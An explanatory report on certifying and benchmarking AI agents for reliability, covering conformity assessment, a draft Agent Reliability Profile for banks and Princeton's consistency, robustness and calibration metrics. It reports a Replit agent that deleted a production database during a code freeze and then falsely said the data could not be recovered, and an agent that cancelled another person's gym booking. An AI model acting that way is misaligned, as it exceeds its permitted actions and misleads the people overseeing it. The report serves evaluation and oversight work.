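# Certifying and Benchmarking AI Vendors for Reliability Across Contexts and Under Emergent Behaviour

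## What it means to certify that an AI system is reliable

Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product, process or organisation meets a stated standard. People rely on such statements when they plug in a kettle or board an aircraft. Buyers, insurers and regulators now want similar independent evidence that an AI system will behave dependably where they mean to use it. They usually get a score on a test of ability, but a high score is a poor guide to how the system will behave once an organisation connects it to real data and lets it act.

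An incident from July 2025 shows the gap. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, an online community for people who build software businesses, was making an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent turns plain-language requests into working software. (An agent is an AI system that can take actions through tools as well as produce text.) Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an order that nothing should change without his permission. According to SaaStr's later account, he gave the agent eleven separate warnings in capitals. The agent still deleted the production database, which held the live data of 1,206 executive records and more than 1,190 company profiles. It then told Lemkin that he could not recover them, but he tried the rollback function and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post that Fortune (2025) quoted, calling it "Unacceptable and should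 never be possible".

Lemkin and the vendor agree that the agent destroyed live data, but other parts of the story are less certain. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Lemkin never posted his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and doubted that a quickly built pet project counted as "production". The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" at empty query results is weak evidence of the cause, because it is generated text from a system that had just been wrong about the rollback.

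He could not have foreseen this from any published score. According to The Stack, the agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which the AI company Anthropic had released that May. Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude 4* (2025), gave their scores as 72.5% and 72.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software-engineering problems, and reported Replit's praise for Opus 4's precision in complex changes. All of this may have been accurate, but Anthropic ran the problems with only two tools, for shell commands and file editing, and the benchmark counts how many problems the resulting code solves. It does not test how an agent treats a customer's live database, whether it respects a freeze, or how it answers a user who asks how to get the data back.

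### Model, agent, product and deployment

"The AI" can mean a model, an agent, a product, a vendor or a deployment, and a score or certificate may cover only one of them. In Lemkin's case, the models came from Anthropic. Replit's agent was the software that passed instructions to the models, gave them tools and executed the commands they produced. Replit was also the vendor, and the product it sold was a subscription service that combined the agent with hosting, databases and a rollback function. The deployment was SaaStr's, meaning the particular configuration of model, software, tools, permissions and environment that one organisation runs for one purpose. In this deployment, the development and live versions of the app shared a single database, and the agent could write to it.

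Replit's main fix was to give each app separate databases for development and live use, and to keep the agent out of the live one by default. The fix didn't change the models or their benchmark scores, but the models could then do much less of this kind of damage.

### The buyer's problem

The vendor of an AI product generally knows more about its weaknesses than the customer does, and has an interest in talking about its strengths. SaaStr's team wrote that it had never occurred to them that the two versions of their app might share a database, while Replit, which had designed the service, was in a position to know. Replit was not responsible for everything its customer didn't know, however. Its quick-start guide described the rollback function, but Lemkin believed the agent instead.

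Certification is one of the older remedies for this. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, describes it as a channel of information in which an examiner checks what the buyer cannot and the buyer reads the result. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration applied this argument to AI in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024). The agency held that a voluntary scheme, if rigorous and independent enough, could help people navigate the market and make vendors compete on trustworthiness. But it thought certifying every AI system before release would be impractical, and several commenters had warned it that mandatory licensing would favour large incumbents over new entrants.

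*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains that a vendor's published accuracy figures do not answer the buyer's question, because average accuracy hides how failures are distributed across tasks. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks ten times, and both succeed in 90% of their attempts. The first agent fails the same ten tasks every time, while the second fails every task once in ten attempts. A buyer of the first agent can find out which ten tasks to leave to staff, but a buyer of the second has to check everything it does.

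Average accuracy also leaves out how severe the failures are. An agent that gets 99% of its jobs right but occasionally wipes a table of customer records may be unusable, while one that gets 95% right and leaves a badly formatted date in the rest may only be a nuisance. Rabanser and colleagues, who cite the Replit deletion among their cases, therefore measure consistency, robustness, predictability and safety separately from accuracy. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Two benchmarks are limited evidence about the whole industry, but the fact that average accuracy omits severity does not depend on them.

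### Contextual reliability and emergent behaviour

Contextual reliability and emergent behaviour cover most of what a fixed test misses, but neither term has a settled definition in certification. In this report, contextual reliability means how dependably a system performs when wording, data, tools, users or operating conditions vary within its intended use. A coding agent that obeys "code freeze" but ignores "please leave everything alone until Monday" has poor contextual reliability, even if its average score is high.

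The phrase also has a narrower sense in machine learning. *Contextual Reliability* (Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) examines which features of its input a model should rely on in each context. For example, a self-driving car should ignore the speed of a car in the next lane that is running a red light, but should respond if that car brakes at a pedestrian crossing, because there may be someone on the road whom only the other driver can see. Always using the other car's speed would be dangerous, as would always ignoring it. The paper therefore measures success by the error in the worst context rather than the average across contexts. This approach suits certification well, although the wider sense of the phrase covers much more than input features.

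Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that did not appear in tests of its parts or of short tasks. (Machine-learning researchers also use "emergent" in a separate sense, for abilities that appear as models grow larger.) The Replit deletion might be an example, since it came after more than 100 hours of work, in a system that combined a capable model, a shared database and a freeze that existed only as text in a conversation. It might equally be an ordinary failure that a ten-minute trial would have exposed. Outsiders cannot tell which, because they have neither Lemkin's full prompts nor any published test of that configuration.

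### The chain behind a certificate

Benchmarks, audits and certification are different things, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A benchmark is a fixed procedure of tasks and scoring that evaluators run on several systems to compare their results. An audit is a systematic examination of records and other evidence against a list of requirements. Either can provide evidence for a certificate, but a certificate also requires attestation, in which somebody reviews the evidence, decides that it is sufficient, and issues a statement that the requirements are met.

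Who performs an assessment matters as much as what it contains. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary, distinguishes activities by first parties, who provide the product being assessed, second parties, who have an interest in using it, and third parties, who are independent of the provider and have no interest in using the product. Anthropic's benchmark figures are first-party results. If SaaStr had tried the agent on a dummy database before trusting it with a real one, that would have been a second-party test. A vendor that hires consultants to carry out an internal audit under its control is still doing first-party work. Vendors may also attest to their own products, but this is called a supplier's declaration of conformity, since only third-party attestation counts as certification. Carnahan and Phelps consider such a declaration adequate where a defect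 would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with bad products.

The chain starts with a standard, which sets the requirements. Carnahan and Phelps prefer standards that specify performance to those that specify design. A performance standard for a water pipe specifies the pressure the pipe must withstand and how to test it, while a design standard prescribes copper of a certain gauge. They also warn about standards that cover the wrong part. A standard for the cord alone is not enough to make a coffee pot electrically safe, because the heating element can be just as dangerous. Certifying an AI agent by its underlying model alone would be the same mistake.

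The next step is to turn the standard into a scheme, which sets rules on what to test, how often, and what to do about defects. The scheme's owner may be a regulator, a trade association, a purchasing agency or the certifier itself. An assessor then examines the product under the scheme, using evidence that may come from laboratory tests, inspection or an audit. The assessor has to be competent to produce that evidence and impartial in judging it.

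In accreditation, a higher body examines an assessor and formally recognises that it is fit for a specific task. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service and the American National Standards Institute's accreditation board do this in their countries. No higher body accredits the accreditation bodies. They declare that they meet the relevant international standard, and some submit to review by their peers.

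If the evidence suffices, the certifier issues a certificate for a definite scope. Buyers tend to overlook the scope, but it determines how useful the certificate is to them. The certifier then carries out surveillance, which means checking repeatedly whether the certified statement is still true. Certifiers of radio transmitters in the United States, for instance, must obtain samples of products they have already approved, from the supplier or the market, test them, and report every year to the Federal Communications Commission. When a product no longer conforms, the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate. In 2020, ISO and IEC, which publish the certification vocabulary, added "expiry" for certificates that lapse on a set date and "restoration" for those reinstated after repairs. Withdrawal protects only the customers who hear about it, which is one reason for certifiers to keep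 public registers.

### Process, controls and behaviour

A certificate with "AI" in its title may attest to any of three things, and a buyer who confuses them can be badly misled.

The most familiar kind of certificate attests to a sound management process. An auditor looks at how an organisation assigns responsibility, assesses risks, writes policies and follows them. ISO 9001 for quality, ISO 27001 for information security and ISO/IEC 42001 for AI all work this way. Such a certificate describes the company, so a vendor could properly hold one even if its agent deleted a customer's data. The Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) found that early AI management standards centred on how organisations make and carry out decisions, and gave no clear direction on whether the goal was safety, trustworthiness, efficiency or profit. The group, convened by the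 University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute and two partners, warned that purchasers could not compare certificates without agreed objectives.

A certificate may instead attest that particular controls exist, such as separate databases, logs of every action, and a human approval step before anything irreversible. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, includes both controls like these and tests. Controls bear more directly on the product than a management process does, and an assessor can often verify them in an afternoon. In Replit's case, a check for separate databases would have found the fault that mattered most. A check for a rollback function would have passed because the function existed and worked, but the agent's false answer nearly kept Lemkin from using it. A control therefore has to work for the people who will rely on it, alongside the agent they will be using, as well as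 exist.

The third possibility is measured behaviour, meaning how often the system did the right thing, and how badly it failed when it did not, over a known number of trials under stated conditions. Most people take "reliable" to mean this. It is the hardest of the three to certify, because the assessor has to build realistic trials, run enough of them to catch rare failures, and consider whether the system will act the same way after the next update. Process and controls can make good behaviour more likely, but only evidence about behaviour supports a claim about how often the system fails.

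Suppose the vendor of a coding agent wants a certificate that the agent will almost never run a destructive command on live data without a person's approval. Before anyone can judge this claim, the certification scheme must define it, including which models and permissions it covers and what counts as destructive. The scheme must also specify how the assessor will measure the behaviour, how certain the result can be when failures are rare, and how long the result holds once the vendor changes the model. Finally, it must identify who vouches for all this and who has checked them.

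## Defining what is certified and under what conditions

Nobody can test the claim that "this vendor is reliable", because it doesn't specify what the vendor's agent was supposed to do. If the agent sends a payment to the wrong account, the vendor can answer that the customer should never have given it payment rights, that the instruction was ambiguous, or that the agent was meant for invoices, not payroll. Any of these answers may be fair. Without an agreed statement of the agent's job and its limits, nobody can tell whether the agent failed or the customer misused it.

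"Reliable" has no settled meaning. *New Paper* (2026), the post that introduced the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, says the AI industry has no good tools for measuring reliability, or even a good definition of it. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that grew out of speed tests for AI hardware, proposed a way around this in a July 2026 letter to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The letter, *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026), argues that useful assurance has to name an operating context, a set of permitted and prohibited actions, and the controls in place, which a bare claim that a system is "safe" does not do.

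*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agent Reliability Profile, a detailed attempt to put this into practice. Mike Hsu, the first author, is a former acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the US regulator of national banks, and co-chairs the MLCommons working group on finance. The design described below is still unproven. The paper is a working draft, circulated for comment in September 2026, with no field results. By late November 2026, no bank appeared to have published a pilot, and published comments on the draft were just as hard to find.

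### The four parts of the claim

By reliability, Hsu and colleagues mean performance and containment under stated conditions over a stated period. An institution that runs an agent would claim that the system functions reliably at a given level of autonomy, in a given setting, for given kinds of action, under given controls. They write the scope of the claim as

$$S(D) = (T, O, A^+, A^-, C)$$

where D is the deployment, T is its autonomy tier, O is its operational design domain (the conditions under which it is meant to work), A⁺ and A⁻ are the sets of permitted and prohibited actions, and C is the control envelope, meaning the safeguards around the agent. The full Profile adds the evidence, the floors (pass-or-fail minimums that a good average cannot offset), the rules on how long the claim holds, and the identity of the issuer. For each part of the scope, some observation would show the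 claim to be false.

The autonomy tier records how much the agent does on its own and who or what takes over when it cannot continue. Hsu and colleagues adapted the scale from the levels used for automated driving.

| Tier | What the agent does | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests only; a person does the work | None needed |
| T1 | Helps with single actions, each of which a person starts | The person |
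| T2 | Carries out a task of several steps, while a person approves every material action | The person |
| T3 | Handles the whole task, and asks for help when uncertain or when it meets a defined hazard | The person, after a handoff |
| T4 | Acts within fixed limits without approval at the time; software blocks anything outside them | The system, by moving to a tested safe state |

A deployment gets status U (unprofiled) if nobody has specified its limits or its fallback, and it then supports no reliability claim. A higher tier is not always more dangerous. For example, a T4 system that stops safely may be less risky than a T3 system that hands over to someone who has stopped paying attention. A tier claim fails when records show that the people in the loop do less than the tier requires, such as when T2 approvals turn out to be automatic.

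The operational design domain covers the use case, the data, the customers, the jurisdiction and the consequences of failure. The draft lists 52 candidate use cases in finance, from mortgage origination to margin calls, and leaves the list open. A domain claim fails if the agent keeps working outside its domain. A market-research agent that receives an instruction about a margin call should refuse it, halt or pass it to a person, as its Profile specifies. To test this, an assessor has to give the agent work outside its domain, which ordinary accuracy tests never include.

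The draft sets out twelve classes of action, from reading a record, which has no side effects, to creating further agents. An action claim fails if the system's permissions allow any class outside the permitted set, even if the agent has not misbehaved. An assessor can therefore refute the claim just by reading the access settings.

A case from Melbourne shows why settings matter more than written rules. SC Media's *The API was built for applications* reports that a man asked his personal AI agent to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent cancelled the place of the person ahead of him, which moved him from fourth to third, and could not undo it. The gym presumably never meant to let one member cancel another's booking, but its booking interface did not check who was cancelling. Under the Profile's rule, a claim that the agent could change only its owner's bookings would have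 been false before the agent did anything.

The control envelope lists the safeguards by layer, drawing on a catalogue of 55. Some act on the model (for instance, making it write out a plan before acting), and others act on its tools (read-only credentials), the surrounding software (approval gates and logs), or the environment (a sandbox, or a way to reverse changes). Two further layers apply to multi-agent systems and shared platforms. The claim fails if a control is documented but missing from the running system.

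This part of the Profile is descriptive. An assessor can establish that a bank's stated controls exist, but the bank and its regulators decide whether they are enough. Two banks could run similar agents, one with strong controls and the other with weak ones, and both could have accurate Profiles, so a reader would learn very little from knowing only that each bank had a Profile.

The parts have to be read together because none of them determines the risk alone. On the action scale alone, a fully autonomous agent that can only read is lower risk than an assistant that prepares a wire transfer for one-click approval, although sensitive data can change that. The OCC takes a similar view in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework it issued to its bank examiners on 4 November. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) According to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig,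 *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), the OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting.

### An agent that sorts financial-crime alerts

Banks use software to flag transactions that might be money laundering, and analysts decide which alerts to dismiss and which to investigate. The draft uses the example of an agent that helps analysts review alerts about retail customers. The agent handles two patterns: structuring, in which somebody splits a large sum into small deposits to stay under a reporting limit, and the rapid movement of funds through an account.

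The claim puts the agent at T2. The agent works an alert from start to finish and recommends what to do, but an analyst must approve before anything happens to the case. The other controls are read-only access to customer data and a record that preserves the evidence. The draft describes the prohibited actions in words, and the table below matches them to the classes they most naturally fit.

| Class | Can it be undone? | The alert-triage agent |
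|---|---|---|
| A1 Read or retrieve | Not applicable | Permitted |
| A2 Analyse or compute | Not applicable | Permitted |
| A3 Draft for a person | Fully | Permitted: case narratives |
| A4 Recommend or route | Fully | Permitted: what to do with the alert |
| A5 Write to internal records | Yes | Not mentioned |
| A6 Submit or commit internally | Partly | Prohibited: closing or deciding a case |
| A7 Communicate externally | Hard to reverse | Prohibited: contacting a customer or third party |
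| A8 Make a bounded transaction | Partly | Prohibited: freezing an account |
| A9 Move funds | No | Not mentioned |
| A10 File with a regulator | No, and it has legal effect | Prohibited |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | No, and it amplifies risk | Not mentioned |
| A12 Delegate or create agents | Amplifies risk | Not mentioned |

The agent must also not share customer data outside the case. Certification has four floors, or minimum requirements. First, the agent must not attempt any prohibited decision, filing or customer contact. Second, it must not invent facts in a narrative, which the draft calls the hard safety floor for this domain. Third, it must recognise cases outside its domain at a rate above a "mandatory threshold". Fourth, an assessor must have verified how it handles customer data. The out-of-scope statement excludes trade-based laundering, terrorist financing, sanctions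 evasion and complex shell companies, along with other jurisdictions and any looser configuration. The claim lapses after a month, or sooner if something material changes.

This is far more informative than "our compliance agent is reliable". A bank that wanted help with sanctions evasion would see at once that the claim did not cover it, and an examiner could check each item on the prohibited list against the access settings.

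The example has gaps, however, that would matter in a real certificate. None of the floors requires the agent to judge the alerts correctly. An agent that recognised out-of-scope cases, described every other case truthfully and then recommended dismissing it could meet all four floors while missing every money launderer in the data. Hsu and colleagues call elsewhere for tests of task-specific correctness, but no minimum result in this example depends on them. The draft also gives no number for the mandatory threshold, so a bank could meet the third floor by choosing a low one.

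The classes on neither list cause a smaller problem. The permitted set stops at A4, so an agent that can write a case note (A5) would make the claim false, even though A5 is not on the prohibited list. But an agent that drafts a narrative has to save it somewhere, and if it saves the draft in the case file, one assessor might call this drafting and another writing to internal records. They would then disagree about whether the claim was true.

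Hsu and colleagues recognize that people may classify deployments inconsistently, so in the first of their five planned phases they would publish the vocabulary and have different people classify the same example deployments. This phase succeeds if two institutions describe a deployment in the same words. In the second phase, banks would compile Profiles of real agents from their own records and measure the effort. Hsu and colleagues say they would stop after this phase if the Profiles took too much effort or did not help anyone make decisions.

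### When approval is only a click

The alert-triage claim depends heavily on the analyst. At T2 a person approves every material action, but a bank can formally meet that requirement by adding an "approve" button. An analyst who had to clear 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each, without breaks, to read the transaction history, check the narrative and decide. After some weeks in which the agent is nearly always right, many people would start approving recommendations without checking them.

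The draft classifies such a deployment by what happens in practice. If the logs show that acceptance is consistently reflexive, the deployment counts as T3, regardless of its settings. The bank must then defend a different claim, which is that the agent can handle the whole task and will call for help when it should. T3 also requires different evidence, so assessors measure whether the agent asks for help at the right moments, how long a person takes to respond and regain competent control, what information reaches that person, and what the agent does in the meantime.

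Even the T3 label may be too generous. A real T3 agent stops and asks when it meets a defined hazard. An agent designed for T2 may have no such hazards defined, because its designers expected a person to check every step. If that person stops checking, nothing replaces the check. By the draft's definitions, a deployment with no specified fallback looks closer to U than to T3, though Hsu and colleagues do not draw this conclusion.

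Several kinds of evidence help show whether reviewers really check what they approve: how long they take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether the screen shows them exactly which record or account the action will affect. This evidence is easy to collect but ambiguous. If the agent's recommendations are right 98% of the time, a perfect reviewer will reject 2% of them, but a reviewer who rejects 2% at random will have the same rejection rate and catch almost none of the errors.

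Habituation testing gets round this by planting proposals that are materially wrong but harmless. The tester counts how many the reviewers catch and blocks the rest before they take effect. The approval step is effective if analysts reject 45 of 50 planted recommendations, but not if they reject only five, however long they spend on each screen. This is much better evidence than an ordinary rejection rate because the tester knows the right answers.

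This evidence is not conclusive, because planted errors may be easier to spot than the agent's real ones, and reviewers who expect a test may be unusually careful for a week. Hsu and colleagues say it is still an open question which log patterns indicate careful review, and whether tests of complacency predict how people handle unusual cases in real operations. They also want protections for staff, since a bank could easily use the results to punish individual reviewers when the workload was to blame.

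The underlying worry is well founded. The draft draws on research, going back to Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the ironies of automation, which finds that people get worse at stepping in when they supervise a machine that is usually right. Bank examiners now have similar guidance. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*, the OCC expects a reviewer to have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or halt an action, and warns that nominally approving actions by clicking a button may not provide meaningful oversight. Greenberg Traurig add that a high volume of approvals can by itself undermine oversight. The framework creates no new requirements for banks, but it gives examiners a reason to ask for the logs.

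### Should the certificate belong to the deployment or the vendor?

No vendor can produce those logs before a sale, which is one of the stronger reasons for attaching the claim to the deployment, as the draft does. A Profile records the configuration, who is accountable for it, and when it was in force. Changing the credentials changes the risk, even if the product is identical. An agent with production credentials can do things that the same agent cannot do in a sandbox with read-only access. Hsu and colleagues therefore accept a vendor's assessment as an input to a Profile but never as a substitute for one.

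MLCommons uses a different unit, the product, in its Agentic Product Maturity Ladder. This collection of benchmarks, published as a prototype in December 2025 (MLCommons, 2025), measures how reliably a product supports a particular task. The two schemes can coexist, since a bank could use the ladder's results to decide what to buy and then profile what it installs.

The main argument for certifying products is cost. Suppose 800 small banks buy the same alert-triage agent, and a proper assessment costs $50,000. Assessing every deployment from scratch would cost $40 million, mostly to repeat the same tests, and many of the banks would have no staff who could run them. If the scheme certifies only individual deployments, banks that cannot afford an assessment will probably go back to trusting the vendor's marketing.

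In March, ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use* (2026) reported that two US bank associations wanted a federal AI centre to develop a reusable "nutrition label", a standard baseline of information for due diligence, with a further layer where risk or complexity is higher. The Responsible AI Institute (2026), a non-profit, announced a finance programme in June with separate tracks for systems that institutions build and systems that they buy. MLCommons argued in its letter that no single agency, provider or deployer can efficiently bear the cost of realistic test environments. The draft acknowledges that shared benchmarks might help banks that lack the resources to evaluate agents.

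In April 2026 the OCC and the other federal banking agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from their revised guidance on model risk, and Hsu and colleagues complained of a vacuum. The November framework fills part of it. According to Greenberg Traurig, a bank that outsources the development or hosting of an AI system generally remains accountable for it, even if the vendor built its product on another company's model. A small bank may therefore be accountable for an agent that it lacks both the skill and the contractual right to test. National Law Review notes that the framework encourages banks to consider whether they have sufficient rights to monitor, test and restrict third-party systems, and whether vendors must warn them of material changes.

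The argument over which unit to certify is easier to settle if the claim is split between the product and each bank's use of it. A product certificate can cover whatever is the same at all 800 banks, such as whether the agent invents facts in its narratives on a common set of cases, or whether the product has any function for moving money. It cannot cover the credentials a particular bank grants, its filing standard, or how carefully its analysts read. These have to be checked at each bank, but checking permissions and sampling an approval log costs much less than retesting the whole agent. Hsu and colleagues suggest that catalogues of tested capabilities could be reused in many Profiles, which would allow some of this saving. They still want a Profile for each combination, because capabilities can fail in new ways when they work together.

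The value of a product certificate therefore depends on how much the vendor configures in advance. In the Replit case, one check of the vendor's database setup could have protected every customer who shared it, whereas requiring each customer to assess its own deployment would have left thousands of amateurs to find the same fault. By contrast, when each bank connects a general-purpose agent to its own systems, a product certificate leaves most of the risk unexamined.

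### Inheriting a claim from a platform

The draft's compromise is the Platform Baseline Profile, a separate claim about the platform people build agents on. Hsu and colleagues had large in-house platforms in mind. BNY, a US bank, reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on one, and the payments company Stripe has connected more than a thousand skills and tools to another. People create and change agents on such platforms too quickly for anyone to assess each from scratch. One ordinary Profile for the whole platform would not work either, because the platform's domain is open and its tools vary from session to session.

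The baseline instead limits what any agent on the platform can do. In every session, the agent must stay at or below a stated autonomy tier unless it passes a defined gate, must have no software route to certain classes of action, and must be unable to reach data outside its authorised context. To support this, the platform needs a closed and versioned registry of tools, a permanent record of what the agent could do in each session, and a map of which Profiles depend on which components. The baseline covers only containment, so an agent could stay within these limits and still do poor work.

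Each hosted agent then has its own Profile, which incorporates the platform's controls by reference. A bank could have an independent assessor examine the platform once, then generate basic Profiles for most agents automatically from configuration records and reserve closer testing for the riskier ones. The same arrangement might suit a vendor that hosts agents for many small banks. The draft's examples are all first-party platforms, so this would extend the proposal, but it would give each small bank an independent claim about the part of the system it cannot inspect.

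The weakness is that if the platform's claim is false, every Profile that rests on it is void. Suppose 3,000 agents use the platform, and an error in a credential template lets agents write to records that they should only read. That one finding would invalidate 3,000 Profiles. The bank would then have to stop all the agents or run them without a valid claim, and whoever had to declare the platform defective would be under heavy pressure to call the error minor.

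The shared fault would exist even without a shared certificate. Hsu and colleagues point out that if each agent had only its own Profile, a flaw in a common component would affect every agent without appearing in any Profile. A baseline at least makes somebody responsible for looking for it. However, assessors of individual agents may stop looking because they assume the platform's assessor has already done so.

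The platform's assessor also has the harder claim to establish. The ceiling applies to every session, so no number of clean sessions can prove that it holds, though a single breach would refute it. The draft therefore bases the assurance mainly on how engineers have built the platform, and uses adversarial testing to look for breaches. It describes testing such a claim across a large fleet of agents as an unsolved problem of method.

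## Measuring reliability when inputs and conditions vary

A bank that has written down its alert-triage agent's job, limits and safeguards still doesn't know how the agent behaves when small things change within those limits. An analyst might type "why was this flagged??" instead of a more formal question, or the team that runs the transaction database might rename a column. Staff would barely notice either change, but the agent might make mistakes. The bank can test for this by making such changes deliberately and running the same work many times.

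Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University have published a protocol for measuring reliability. Its twelve metrics cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, four concerns that recur in the standards for aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and industrial control. They explain in *New Paper* that they chose the metrics before running any experiments, so that their expectation of slow progress could not influence the choice.

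They tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, using two existing benchmarks. From GAIA, they used 165 questions that most people can answer but that require an agent to search the web, read files and combine several facts. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database. It passes if the database ends up in the correct state. They used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

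### Running the same task five times

Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. Where vendors allowed it, the testers set the temperature to zero to minimise randomness in the model's choice of words. Outcomes still varied, which Rabanser and colleagues attributed to causes such as rounding differences on busy servers.

Outcome consistency measures how far an agent's five results on a task agree with one another. If p₁ is the share of runs that succeed on the first task, p₂ the share on the second, and so on up to the last of T tasks, the formula is

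$$\text{Outcome consistency} = \frac{(2p_1-1)^2+(2p_2-1)^2+\dots+(2p_T-1)^2}{T}$$

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Here are two invented agents with the same accuracy:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Accuracy | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 80% | (1 + 0.36 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.47 |
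| Agent B | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 80% | (1 + 1 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.68 |

On this evidence, a buyer could give agent B the first two tasks and leave the third to staff, whereas agent A got only one task right every time.

A related measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task k times in a row. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, this chance is pᵏ, which the tester averages over tasks. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, which suits a programmer who can generate several pieces of code and keep one that works. *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (Schmid, 2025) considers a customer-support agent that fails one request in three. Its pass@3 is 96%, but its pass^3 is only 30%.

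Researchers at Sierra introduced pass^k with their benchmark, τ-bench. According to *build for reliability*, from the newsletter The Working Prototype, the best models in early tests completed fewer than half of the retail tasks on a single attempt and fewer than a quarter on all eight attempts.

An agent that always fails has perfect outcome consistency but a pass^k of zero. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate model answers only 12.9% of questions correctly, yet it ties for the highest outcome consistency, at 0.84. A certificate that quoted only outcome consistency would make a nearly useless product look reliable. But a buyer can't tell from a low pass^k whether the agent fails the same tasks every time or different ones. The simplest remedy is to publish the number of successes for each task, from which anyone can calculate both measures.

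Consistency figures from the study's earlier preprint are unreliable because the team used a formula that overestimated the spread of results. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the error pushed the score of every task without unanimous results below zero, and the code then replaced it with zero. Four successes out of five therefore scored the same as three. Under the old formula, agents A and B would have scored 0.33 and 0.67. The 30% to 75% range the team gave in *New Paper* predates the correction, so the figures below come from the final version.

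Princeton chose the corrected formula to describe the runs that the testers observed, but a buyer wants to know about future runs. In a small number of runs, chance alone produces some agreement. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would have a true consistency of 0, but it would score 0.20 on average with five runs and 0.05 with 20.

The other consistency metrics cover how the agent works. One compares the mix of actions between runs, for example how often the agent searches or edits, and another compares their order. A bank that has to explain its decisions to an examiner may care about both, even when every run ends in the right answer. The last compares cost and time. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a data-analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens (the units of text for which vendors charge) on one request and 50,000 on an identical one.

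### Changing the wording, the data and the tools

To measure robustness, the testers changed one condition at a time and compared the agent's accuracy with its accuracy under normal conditions:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{changed}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{normal}}},\,1\right)$$

An agent that completes 80% of its tasks normally and 60% after a change has a robustness score of 0.75, the second rate divided by the first. This ratio measures how much performance the agent loses, but not how good it was to begin with. On GAIA, the only model with a perfect robustness score is 34.4% accurate. The ratio can also miss new failures, because an agent that fails ten tasks before the change and ten different ones afterwards still scores 1.

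For the paraphrase test, OpenAI's GPT-4o generated five versions of each task in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The τ-bench customer kept the same style for the rest of the conversation.

It is hard to reword a task without making it easier or harder, as an example in the paper by Rabanser and colleagues shows. The original task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One rewording names both France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify them. Other rewordings could just as easily lose a detail. The paper's clean-up step removes stray formatting and very short outputs, but it doesn't check meaning. If a certificate depended on this test, somebody would have to read the paraphrases first.

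The second test changed the format of data and tools. In τ-bench, for example, a departure time of "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM", the field "flight_number" became "flightNumber", and the reply was wrapped in an extra layer of structure. In GAIA, the testers also changed the capitalization, date format and tone of the question itself, so a GAIA score on this test partly measures the same thing as the paraphrase test.

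The third test simulated breakdowns. Each call to a tool had a 20% chance of triggering a fault, such as a timeout, a server error or a truncated reply. According to the pseudocode in the paper, the test software then retried the call up to three times, with successive chances of success of 30%, 50% and 70%, before the agent saw any problem. Only about 2.1% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would then have returned a fault to the agent, and an agent making 20 calls would have met no faults in about two runs out of three.

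Nine in ten of the simulated faults were also obvious failures, such as timeouts. An incomplete, garbled or empty reply is more dangerous because the agent may mistake it for a real answer and conclude, for example, that a customer has no bookings. High scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that an agent can cope when its tools break.

### Confidence ratings

An agent's mistakes are much easier to manage if it can flag doubtful answers. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, with no indication that this might be wrong. The airline's policy did not allow such claims, and a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay damages.

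To test for this, Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent, after every task, to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They then calculated calibration, which is how closely the stated confidence matches the actual rate of success:

$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1-\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\left|\bar{y}_b-\bar{c}_b\right|$$

The tester sorts N tasks into B groups by stated confidence. For each group, n is the number of tasks, ȳ is the share that succeeded and c̄ is the average confidence. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on 50 tasks and 60% on another 50, and completes 30 tasks in each group. Its success rate is 60% in both groups, so it is overconfident by 30 points in the first and its confidence is accurate in the second. Its calibration is therefore 1 − (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.85.

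An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and completes 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a manager decide which cases to check. The protocol therefore also measures discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The third measure in this group, the Brier score, combines calibration and discrimination. The protocol calculates it as 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome.

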